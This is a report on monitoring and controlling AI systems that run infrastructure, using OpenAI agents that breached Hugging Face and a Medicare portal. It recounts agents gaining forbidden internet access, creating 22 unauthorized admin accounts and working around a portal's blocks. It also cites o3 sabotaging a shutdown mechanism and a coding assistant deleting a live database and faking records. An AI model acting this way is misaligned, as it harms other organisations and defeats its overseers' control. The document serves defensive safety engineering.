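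| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents and had internet access that OpenAI did not allow | The leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the messages or their significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool, then its responders | Suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
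| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems, then its responders | An internal software service had failed, and someone had changed its accounts and settings without authorization | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its live systems | It contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing which AI model was behind it |
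| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool, then its responders | Unusual use of accounts in OpenAI's own research systems | They began stopping the tests and investigated |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | Credentials that OpenAI had found in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | They connected the two investigations |

OpenAI's monitoring produced a relevant alert more than two weeks before the breach, and people read it. They correctly traced the activity to a test, but they treated this explanation as an approval. OpenAI had not intended the activity on the network, although the test itself was allowed to run. Reconciliation calls for an alarm on every difference that no approval covers, and it fails if staff can close the alarm with any plausible explanation.

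The 5 July alert supports the rival view that operators should monitor the service itself. An outage prompted the investigation, and responders found only afterwards that agents had created an account after taking over the service on 26 June. A nightly comparison of accounts could have revealed it about a week earlier, provided the agents could not also alter the comparison. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, none of which would have been on an approved list.

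Restoring a known good state removes unauthorized changes, but it also restores every weakness that engineers overlooked, as the response to the July outage shows. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had unintended internet access again, because the rebuilt service contained another flaw that nobody knew about.

When OpenAI (2026) first announced its role, on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the more precise technical report five weeks later, the 19 July alert concerned the agents' actions inside OpenAI that played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Twelve days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the discovery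 that OpenAI's own models were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned an analysis from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes all four occasions when people at OpenAI noticed something.

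OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but a test on a known incident cannot measure how many harmless runs the system would also flag. If it flagged too many, responders would again have to decide which alerts to explain away.

### Who noticed the Medicare access

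The second case took longer to come to light. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It informed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the access.

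*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual claims or medical histories, and that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company for the delay and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

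Comparing the server's files with an earlier record might have detected the agent's activity. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had created a small test file on the server, which was an unauthorized change, though harmless. The comparison would have worked only if the file was still there when it was run. Albanese also said that the portal had blocked the agent, and that the agent then found a way around the blocks. If the portal logged those refusals, an alarm for repeated refusals followed by unusual access could have prompted someone to investigate that morning.

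### Why an affected site may notice first

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, although OpenAI had far more information about them. This was partly because OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, so its staff had reason to expect suspicious activity. At Hugging Face, nobody had a legitimate reason to collect the company's credentials over a weekend, so the same behaviour stood out.

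The evidence was also split between organisations. An AI operator's network log can show outgoing connections, their destinations and how much data they carried, but what the agent did at the other end usually appears only in the other organisation's logs. If the water company's AI had used a stolen password to enter a supplier's computer, the company might have seen an ordinary encrypted connection while the supplier saw a login from an unfamiliar address.

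Scale also makes the AI operator's task harder. OpenAI had to find the Medicare access among billions of runs, whereas Services Australia had only to watch its own portal. Hugging Face had a smaller problem than OpenAI, but its record of the intruder's actions still contained more than 17,000 events. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, and the company then used AI to reconstruct events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the records because they contained real attack commands, so it had to use a model on its own computers. Any operator that plans to use AI to read its logs should test beforehand whether the model will process them.

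An affected site has these advantages only if it monitors itself. No alarm went off at Services Australia in June, and users of the portal had no reason to complain. Even Hugging Face may have lost time at first. The intrusion ran through a weekend, and the company later improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could reconstruct the July breach alone. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not whose AI it was, and OpenAI had files whose significance it did not understand. Their security teams made the connection within a day of OpenAI's alert, after they compared credentials and Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its warning to a Services Australia email address for tips from the public. The agency has security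 analysts on duty around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox once a day, and the warning went unread for almost 36 hours.

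## The case for watching whether people can still take control

OpenAI's responders explained away a relevant alert, and the warning to Services Australia sat unread. In both cases the information was available, but nobody acted on it. System-safety theorists argue that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control. An operator should therefore monitor all the interactions between the AI, the people who oversee it and the process they control.

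The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which no part broke. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had sensors on its legs so that its software could shut down the engines on landing. The sensors also produced a false landing signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Checking each component would not have revealed the problem. Nor would comparing the software's commands with an approved list, because the software was supposed to control the engines.

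### Four ways a command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as a town without water, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a nearly empty tank. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. At the water company, operators control the AI, the AI controls the pumps, and both receive readings from the plant. For each command, the analysts work out when it would create a hazard and what could cause a person or machine to give it then.

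Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Context matters because braking is right when an aircraft lands but dangerous when it takes off. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, and all four can apply to a single command at the water company, "run pump 2".

| Kind of unsafe command | Example | What a monitor can measure |
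|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The AI leaves the pump off while the tank drains towards its fire reserve | Minutes with the pump off and the level low and falling |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The AI runs the pump into a burst main | Difference between the flow leaving the site and the flow reaching the streets it supplies |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The AI starts the pump before the outlet valve has opened | Seconds between the valve opening and the pump starting |
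| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The AI keeps the pump running after the tank is full | Minutes of pumping after the level reaches the top |

If the pump delivers 400 cubic metres an hour and customers use 300, every five minutes of pumping into a full tank spills about eight cubic metres. The pump's speed may stay within its limits throughout. The company should monitor for pumping into a full tank even if a float switch is meant to stop the pump, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume that safeguards can fail.

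They also claim that the four kinds are provably complete. That claim covers only the kinds, so someone still has to think of specific cases such as the burst main. The method therefore shares a weakness with alarms on causes and lists of approvals, but it gives engineers a more systematic way to write the list.

The same analysis works for commands that people give. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI coding agent inside a company that develops AI. One of the unsafe commands in the paper is a shutdown order that comes after the agent has done harm. The order may be late because the warning was delayed, or because staff recognised the danger but had to wait for a decision. Monitoring only the AI would miss the second cause.

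### The AWS outage of October 2025

An AWS outage shows how commands that each follow the rules can together cause a failure. It began in the Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. Conventional automation made the decisions, with no AI involved.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the trouble started with the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program regularly made new lists of the database's network addresses, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, published them. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its list was newer than the published one. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, a second Enactor published a much newer list, which the slow one then overwrote with its old list. The second Enactor then deleted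 old lists, as designed, including the one now in use. This left the address record empty and prevented every Enactor from publishing another list.

In STPA terms, the slow Enactor gave its command too late and relied on a check that was no longer valid. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) calls a controller's picture of what it controls its "process model" and notes that accidents often occur when this model is wrong.

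The automation could not repair the record, so people had to. Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. During this work, they also had to repair some of their own internal tools.

The recovery then set off two more failures. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of their registrations and tried to renew them all. There were so many that the attempts expired before the software could finish them, and it kept putting them back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the software, and by 5:28 a.m. it had registered every server.

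New servers then went into service before their network settings had arrived. The servers' health checks alternated between failure and success, although the machines were healthy. Each failure took working capacity out of service, and the next success brought it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that removed still more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., 82 minutes after customers' connection errors began to rise. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic response, and the healthy capacity returned to service.

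### Signs of unsafe escalation

An obvious sign of unsafe escalation is a rising rate of action, such as when an agent that normally needs five commands for a repair has already issued fifty. The water company's AI always sends a setting every five minutes, so the company would have to add up the sizes of the changes instead of counting commands. Suppose a main bursts while a pump is running at 1,000 revolutions per minute. The AI is allowed to add up to 100 at a time, so five increases can take the pump to its limit of 1,450 in 20 minutes without breaking a rule.

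Fast action can also be the right response to an emergency, so the monitor should compare the AI's actions with their effects. If pressure keeps falling after the AI makes three increases in a row, an alarm could go off 15 minutes after the first increase, just before the fourth. A steep morning peak might look the same, so staff would have to compare the flows in and out of the main to tell the two apart.

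Repeated reversals are another sign. Water demand that peaks in the morning and evening requires about four large changes of direction a day. If the AI makes six in an hour, it may be reacting to the effects of its own commands. At AWS, a count of how often the same server left and re-entered service would have shown this pattern.

Retries are harder to notice because the system looks busy. Suppose a program can register 1,000 servers a minute and each request expires after five minutes. Once more than 5,000 requests are waiting, the ones at the back expire before their turn and rejoin the queue. These numbers are invented, but AWS describes the same problem. The number of attempts stays high while the share that succeeds falls towards zero, so the operator should monitor the success rate.

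An intervention widens when an agent repairing one program also begins to restart others. An operator can count how many different pumps, sites and accounts the AI has touched since an alert. Permissions usually grow more slowly, over weeks or months. Carlucci and colleagues describe a possible drift in which exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarm rules that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the work increases. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once. An operator can track this drift by the number and age of the exceptions.

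The last sign is a drop in a margin, such as the water company's fire reserve or AWS's spare capacity. Load balancers distribute requests among servers, and after the outage AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single one can remove when health checks fail. An operator could also set an alarm well below such a limit.

### Signs of lost control

Loss of control depends partly on time, because a switch that takes too long to work does not protect people. Carlucci and colleagues ask whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes before serious harm occurs.

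Ignored commands are the plainest sign that people can no longer take control. When an operator orders a pump to slow down, the monitor should compare the order with the pump's measured speed, because a message that the AI has received the order does not show that the pump has slowed. The cause may be as simple as a broken network connection, but there is some evidence that language models can also interfere with attempts to shut them down. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made this rarer but did not stop it in every model. These were laboratory tests, and o3 was not running any infrastructure.

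It is sometimes correct not to follow an order. Leveson and Thomas point out that pilots may disobey air traffic control when safety requires it, and the water company's gateway might rightly reject an order to stop the last running pump. The monitor should record such a rejection with its reason, and raise an alarm when an order has no effect and there is no explanation.

A handover can fail because the operator and the AI both keep sending commands, or because neither does. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel may make wrong assumptions about each other's actions. The company can record whether the operator or the AI controls each pump at every moment, and raise an alarm if an AI command reaches a pump after the switch to manual.

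Operators can also be wrong about the state of the plant, as the pilots were about their aircraft when a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that sense the aircraft's weight did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop faster. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment. The water company can test for such errors once a shift by asking operators, before they look at the screen, which pumps are running, who controls them and whether the tanks are filling.

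*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds that an update can change an AI while staff still expect it to behave as before. It also discusses AI systems that process information and act much faster than the people overseeing them. Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in public descriptions of AI developers' controls, and they question whether that is short enough given how fast an agent acts. In 30 minutes, the water company's AI would send 18 settings to its three sites.

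People may also be unwilling to intervene even when they could do so in time. According to Barrett and colleagues, an organisation can depend on an AI so heavily that switching it off would cause serious disruption or expense. The water company could usefully measure how many hours each site can run without the AI and how many people on duty know how to run the site themselves.

Carlucci and colleagues cite some definitions of loss of control that require the loss to be permanent and others that include temporary departures from intended behaviour. Operators need to monitor for both. At AWS the loss was temporary, because engineers could repair by hand what the automation could not. For about an hour and a half, some customers also had trouble signing in to the console they use to manage their services.

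A loss of control becomes lasting when people no longer have the means to regain it. If the last person who can run the water company's pumps by hand retires, no reading changes, so to notice the loss the company would have to keep a record of who has run them by hand in the past six months. Even a temporary loss of control can do permanent harm, for instance if untreated water reaches customers before staff regain it.

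### What researchers have tested

STPA itself has a long record in safety engineering. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus others, at a lower cost. But they advocate the method, and the evidence they cite is mainly workshop presentations. None of four recent attempts to anticipate loss of control of AI has been tested on operating infrastructure.

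Barrett and colleagues list possible causes for each part of a control loop. They tried the list on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent searches chat messages for bomb threats. Their analysis covers people controlling a process that contains an AI, but not arrangements like the water company's, where an automated AI controller stands between the people and the process. The company could still use much of the list, including its advice to treat poor or missing audits as an early sign that control is weakening.

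Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic AI developer from public documents and identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the controls those documents describe. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it. The water company could look for the same gap by asking who is allowed to switch off the AI at three in the morning. But the researchers had no operational data and say they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice.

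Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They list seven indicators, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without authorization, and define six warning levels:

- **Level 0:** no indicators observed anywhere.
- **Level 1:** indicators only in research or controlled tests.
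- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree.
- **Level 3:** consistent patterns across several deployments.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** controls that no longer work, and harm on a large scale.

They take no position on which level applies today. The levels mostly describe AI in general, so they could rise while nothing changed at the water company, or stay low while its operators lost the ability to run the pumps.

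Only the fourth attempt includes a numerical test of its predictions. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It divides these into 13 aspects and measures them with 29 tasks. It then multiplies the three factor scores, so a model that scores near zero on one factor gets a low total even if the other two scores are high.

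The researchers then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a second AI reviewing the record afterwards did not detect it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, so the scores explained about 71% of the variation between models. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.95. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57, so the scores explained about 32% of the variation.

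The framework could help the water company choose between language models before it installs one as an agent. It doesn't measure whether the operators can take over, and it would not suit the company's present AI, which calculates pump speeds and has no motives to score. That AI could drain all three tanks because of a wrong demand forecast, without showing any of the behaviour the framework measures.

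### Vague signs, late signs and override drills

The warning levels leave a lot to interpretation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 and created more than 4,000 fake user records. Their report calls the event isolated, which fits Level 2, but it also finds three indicators, as well as concealment and real damage, all of which appear under Level 4. Two people could therefore disagree about how urgent the same evidence is. "Widening scope" is just as vague until an operator decides how many pumps or accounts are too many.

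The signs may also come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use, and that people may no longer have enough time to contain it. Loss of control can also go unnoticed, because an operator can discover that the AI ignores a command only by sending one. If nobody has used the manual switch for a year, the next attempt may come in an emergency.

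A timed override drill partly answers both objections, because it replaces a judgement with a measured time and tests the switch before anyone needs it. The water company could start the drill when one site's tank is full, by simulating readings of a burst main there. The operators, who don't know it is a drill, have to notice the alarm, identify the problem, switch the real pumps to manual and run the site by hand for an hour. A supervisor stands by to end the drill if the real pressure drops.

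The clock starts with the simulated burst, so the result is a rehearsed detection-to-containment time. Suppose the alarm appears after two minutes, the operator notices it six minutes later, and the diagnosis takes another nine. A manager's approval then takes four minutes, switching to manual takes one, and confirmation from the pumps takes three. The total is 25 minutes, but the AI could have brought the pump to full speed in 20. Letting operators switch to manual without approval would cut the total to 21 minutes, which is still too long, so the company would also have to make the alarm more noticeable or the diagnosis easier.

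The same drill can reveal other signs of lost control. Operators can check the record for any AI commands that reached the pumps after the switch, and they can write down what they believed was happening at each stage. If managers refuse to hold the drill because the site cannot run for an hour without the AI, the company has learned that it depends too heavily on the AI. It should repeat the drill after every major update, because Carlucci and colleagues warn that a new model can behave differently overnight while the safeguards still fit the old one.

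There appears to be no published trial of such drills on AI-controlled infrastructure. The nearest support comes from Barrett and colleagues, who recommend regular audits of control, and from Carlucci and colleagues, who want AI developers to report the time between alert and intervention. AWS is building tests of the recovery software that got stuck in October 2025, though these will test the software more than the people.

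Staff who expect a drill will react faster than usual, so some drills should take place at night and without notice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report from several experiments that a language model may also behave differently if it detects a test, so the commands used in a drill should look the same as in ordinary operation. A good result in a drill for a burst main does not show that staff could handle a wrong forecast at all three sites at once. If a pump can cause serious damage within seconds, even a well-practised operator will be too slow, so the company needs an automatic trip that stops the pump.

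## The case for a separate protective system

An automatic trip works even if nobody notices an alarm or figures out what the AI is doing. Functional-safety engineers, who design equipment that keeps a plant safe when another part of it fails, would therefore give the water company a simple device separate from the AI. The device measures the water level with its own sensor and stops the pumps when the level nears a limit. It does so whether the cause is a wrong forecast, a software fault or an attacker, so its designers do not need to understand the AI.

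The same approach works for any controller that nobody can verify, including a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient who presses a button to get more morphine after surgery. Nobody can prove that the patient will press it sensibly, so engineers have to make the pump safe whatever the patient does.

### Separating control from protection

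The approach is set out in two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries. They distinguish the control system, which keeps the process running, from the protective system, which consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires companies to keep an ordinary control system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the protective one, though the two may exchange information. The second edition, which BSI adopted as a British standard in *Functional safety* (2017), kept this principle. Canadian nuclear rules are stricter and require complete separation, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

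The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), an industry guide, lists the reasons for keeping the protective system separate from the control system. Separation makes it less likely that one fault disables both, and it makes the protective system easier to test and to secure against intruders. It also lets staff change the control system without touching the protective one. This last reason matters a great deal with AI, because the water company could install a new version of its model every month and still rely on a trip that has not changed for years.

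HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, counts control system failure as a possible cause of an accident, and does not count the control system as protection against an accident it causes. A company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). People are not very reliable protection either. HSE's typical figure is that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training.

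Suppose the water company's trip fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the AI starts to overfill the tank once in 11 years, the water will exceed its limit about once in 1,100 years. If the AI starts to overfill it once a year, the water will exceed its limit about once in 100 years. The engineers therefore need to know how often the AI fails, but not why. A model installed last month has too short a record to show that it fails only once in 11 years. IEC requires companies to compare how often the protective system has to act with the rate they assumed, so the water company should record and review every trip, including those that worked.

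The standards also restrict AI inside the protective system. The 2003 edition rules out artificial intelligence at the second of four safety levels for one class of general-purpose logic unit. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in operational technology. In its guidance, HSE calls a learning system in direct control of a process novel and asks for an assessment of its risks. Functional-safety engineers prefer to have conventional safety functions protect equipment that an AI controls, an arrangement covered in ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

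Many plants no longer keep the two systems fully apart. The 61508 Association reports that older designs have separate networks, tools and often suppliers, but that designs with a shared network are increasingly common. In some of these, engineers also configure both systems from the same workstation. At the water company, an AI agent with access to that workstation might be able to change the trip as well as the pump speeds.

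### The Simplex architecture

A trip usually stops the process. The Simplex architecture, which Sha originated, keeps it running by handing control to a simpler controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. At the water company, it could work like this:

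1. The AI proposes a pump speed for the next five minutes.
2. The monitor calculates the highest level the tank could reach in that time.
3. It checks whether the fallback, which turns the pump off at a high level and on at a low one, could still keep the tank within its limits from there.
4. If so, the monitor passes the AI's command to the pump. If not, it rejects the command and gives control to the fallback.
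5. It repeats the check for every new command, and returns control to the AI only when the level is well within the limits again.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback can keep the process safe from then on. Some states are safe but not recoverable. A tank one centimetre below its limit has not overflowed yet, but it will if the pump takes several minutes to stop.

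Sha's monitor rejects any command that might take the process out of the region where the fallback can control it. It accepts all other commands, even those that nobody can confirm are correct, so the AI could waste electricity for hours without triggering the fallback.

Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of use. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. The fallback is a single prepared manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

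According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system beneath them would remove the protection. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha add in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the process behaves, and a fallback designed for the old behaviour may no longer work. For instance, if a valve at the water company jams half open, the tank may keep filling after the fallback has ordered the valve shut.

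### Calculating the trip point

A protective device has to act before the process reaches the limit. A common method, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the process can change and how long each time step lasts.

Suppose the level must never exceed L = 5.00 metres. The sensor can be wrong by up to e = 0.05 metres, and the level can rise by at most r = 0.02 metres a minute. Stopping the rise takes up to t = 3 minutes, because the device waits for two high readings in a row, which can take two minutes, and the inlet valve needs another minute to close. If the sensor shows a level m, the real level may be as high as m + e, and it can rise by another r × t before the valve has closed. The total, m + e + r × t, must not exceed L. The highest acceptable trip point is therefore:

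m = L − r × t − e = 5.00 − 0.02 × 3 − 0.05 = 4.89 metres

This calculation does not depend on how the AI chooses its settings, but it assumes that the AI cannot change the rate of rise or the sensor. If the AI can change either, the margin disappears.

| Situation | Calculation | Highest level after a trip at 4.89 m |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 4.89 + 0.05 + 0.02 × 3 | 5.00 m |
| The AI starts a second pump and doubles the rate of rise | 4.89 + 0.05 + 0.04 × 3 | 5.06 m |
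| The AI recalibrates the sensor, which now reads 0.20 m too low | 4.89 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.02 × 3 | 5.20 m |
| Both | 4.89 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.04 × 3 | 5.26 m |

The company can account for the second pump by calculating the fastest rise from what all the pumps and pipes could physically deliver, not from what the AI has done so far. With two pumps, the trip point drops to 4.83 metres, which reduces storage by six centimetres.

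No safety margin is wide enough if an AI can change the sensor's calibration, because an AI that can shift the reading by 20 centimetres can probably shift it by two metres. The protective sensor therefore has to be out of the AI's reach. IEC requires sensors with built-in software to be write-protected against accidental remote changes, unless a safety review allows write access. HSE also suggests comparing the protective sensor's reading with the control system's. If each can be wrong by 5 centimetres, a difference of more than 10 centimetres means that at least one is faulty, and it should trigger an alarm for staff.

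The command to stop needs the same care because, as HSE notes, actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. HSE is also wary of motor controls with their own software, and recommends that the trip signal act directly on the contactor, the switch that cuts power to the motor.

### Google's cooling system and its successors

Google's 2018 data-centre cooling system had several protections of this kind. According to DeepMind, it checked each action against two sets of constraints and discarded any action in which the AI had low confidence. If the AI violated a constraint, the system would switch automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Even so, savings relative to past performance rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

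This design is closer to Simplex than to a separate protective system. DeepMind describes a local control system that checked the AI's commands, but does not mention an independent trip with its own sensors. It also published no figures on how often the system had to leave AI control, which makes the protection harder for outsiders to judge than the savings.

Later systems kept the fallback to conventional control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments, reported by Luo and colleagues in 2022, in which an AI managed the cooling of two commercial buildings. The AI set targets for the existing controllers and handed control back to them when it found no safe action. However, it judged safety using a prediction model and a cautious margin, so the limits held only if the model was right, whereas a separate trip would not have depended on the model.

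Phaidra (2026), which sells AI agents for data-centre cooling, reports tests on live clusters of AI chips. Its agent responded to a sudden rise in heat in under ten seconds, compared with three to five minutes for conventional controllers, and reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%. Phaidra concludes that data centres can safely use warmer cooling water, which saves energy. However, warmer water may weaken the fallback, because if the agent fails, a slower conventional controller has to take over with less time before the chips get too hot. By the rule that applies to the Boeing 777, the water should stay cool enough for the slower controller to cope. The chips have some protection of their own, because they slow down when they overheat.

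At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco and the equipment maker Yokogawa put learning agents in control of a unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's existing safety and interlock functions remained intact, as functional-safety engineers would want. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine, a chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. The report gives no figure for how often the interlocks had to act.

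The size of these savings is somewhat uncertain. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators assessing their own facilities. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

### Trials around learning controllers

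Researchers have tested protective systems mostly on vehicles and robots. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a path-following mobile robot with several fallback controllers instead of one. As the robot runs, the software calculates which states the fallbacks can recover from in the current conditions, and it can switch safely between fallbacks. The researchers tested this in a mathematical model, then in a detailed simulator that included effects the model left out, and finally on a physical robot. The system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected the robot from the mistakes of a controller that had learned by imitation.

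Proving in advance that a fallback is safe can be difficult, especially if it is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

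Running several copies of a learned component does not replace a fallback that uses a different method, because the copies can share design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason Simplex combines different methods.

There appears to be no comparable published trial on an operating water system, power grid or cloud service. The results for robots may not carry over to these systems, because a robot can often just stop. A fallback typically halts the system or performs another basic safe operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

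### When stopping is itself a failure

Stopping the pumps prevents an overflow, but after a few hours customers have no water. The reservoir has a lower limit as well as an upper one, so the pumps can't safely stay on or off for long. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep working and fails if it loses the electricity, water or other supplies it needs.

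A name service, the directory in which programs look up each other's network addresses, cannot be stopped safely. Switching it off has much the same effect as the empty address record in the AWS outage of October 2025, because programs can no longer find the services they need. A protective device could reject an empty record and keep the last valid one in use. That gains time, but the old record becomes less accurate as servers are added and removed.

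Needless trips can also do harm, as when AWS's automation repeatedly removed and restored healthy capacity during the same outage. HSE says trips should not reset themselves without good reason, and IEC normally requires a process to stay in its safe state until someone resets it. Such a rule would have stopped this cycle at AWS, but it would also have kept healthy machines out of service until an engineer intervened.

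Extra sensors can reduce needless trips. HSE mentions voting, in which the device acts only if at least two of three sensors detect a problem. If each sensor has a 1% chance of wrongly reading high at a given moment, the chance that at least two do so is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This figure holds only if the sensors fail independently.

Some limits depend on other sites. If the reservoir can also receive water from a neighbouring site, how fast it can fill depends on the neighbour's pumps, so engineers cannot calculate the trip point from their own equipment alone. Three trips that are each safe alone can also leave the whole town without water if they happen together. IEC requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous when they occur together.

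### Graded fallback

Defenders of protective systems reply that a fallback can have several levels between full AI control and a complete stop. Aircraft already work this way because pilots cannot switch off the controls in mid-air. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists normal, alternate and direct laws for Airbus models from the A320 to the A380, plus a mechanical backup. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to set thresholds for leaving AI control and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation without disrupting critical services.

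The water company and a name service could use grades like these:

| Grade | Water company | Name service |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The AI sets the pump speeds | The AI publishes new address lists |
| Restricted | The AI may choose only from a narrow range of speeds | Software rejects any list that is empty or much shorter than the last one |
| Conventional | Float switches start and stop the pumps | The last valid list stays in use |
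| Manual | Operators run the pumps | Engineers edit the addresses |
| Stop | A separate device stops the pumps at 4.89 metres | None |

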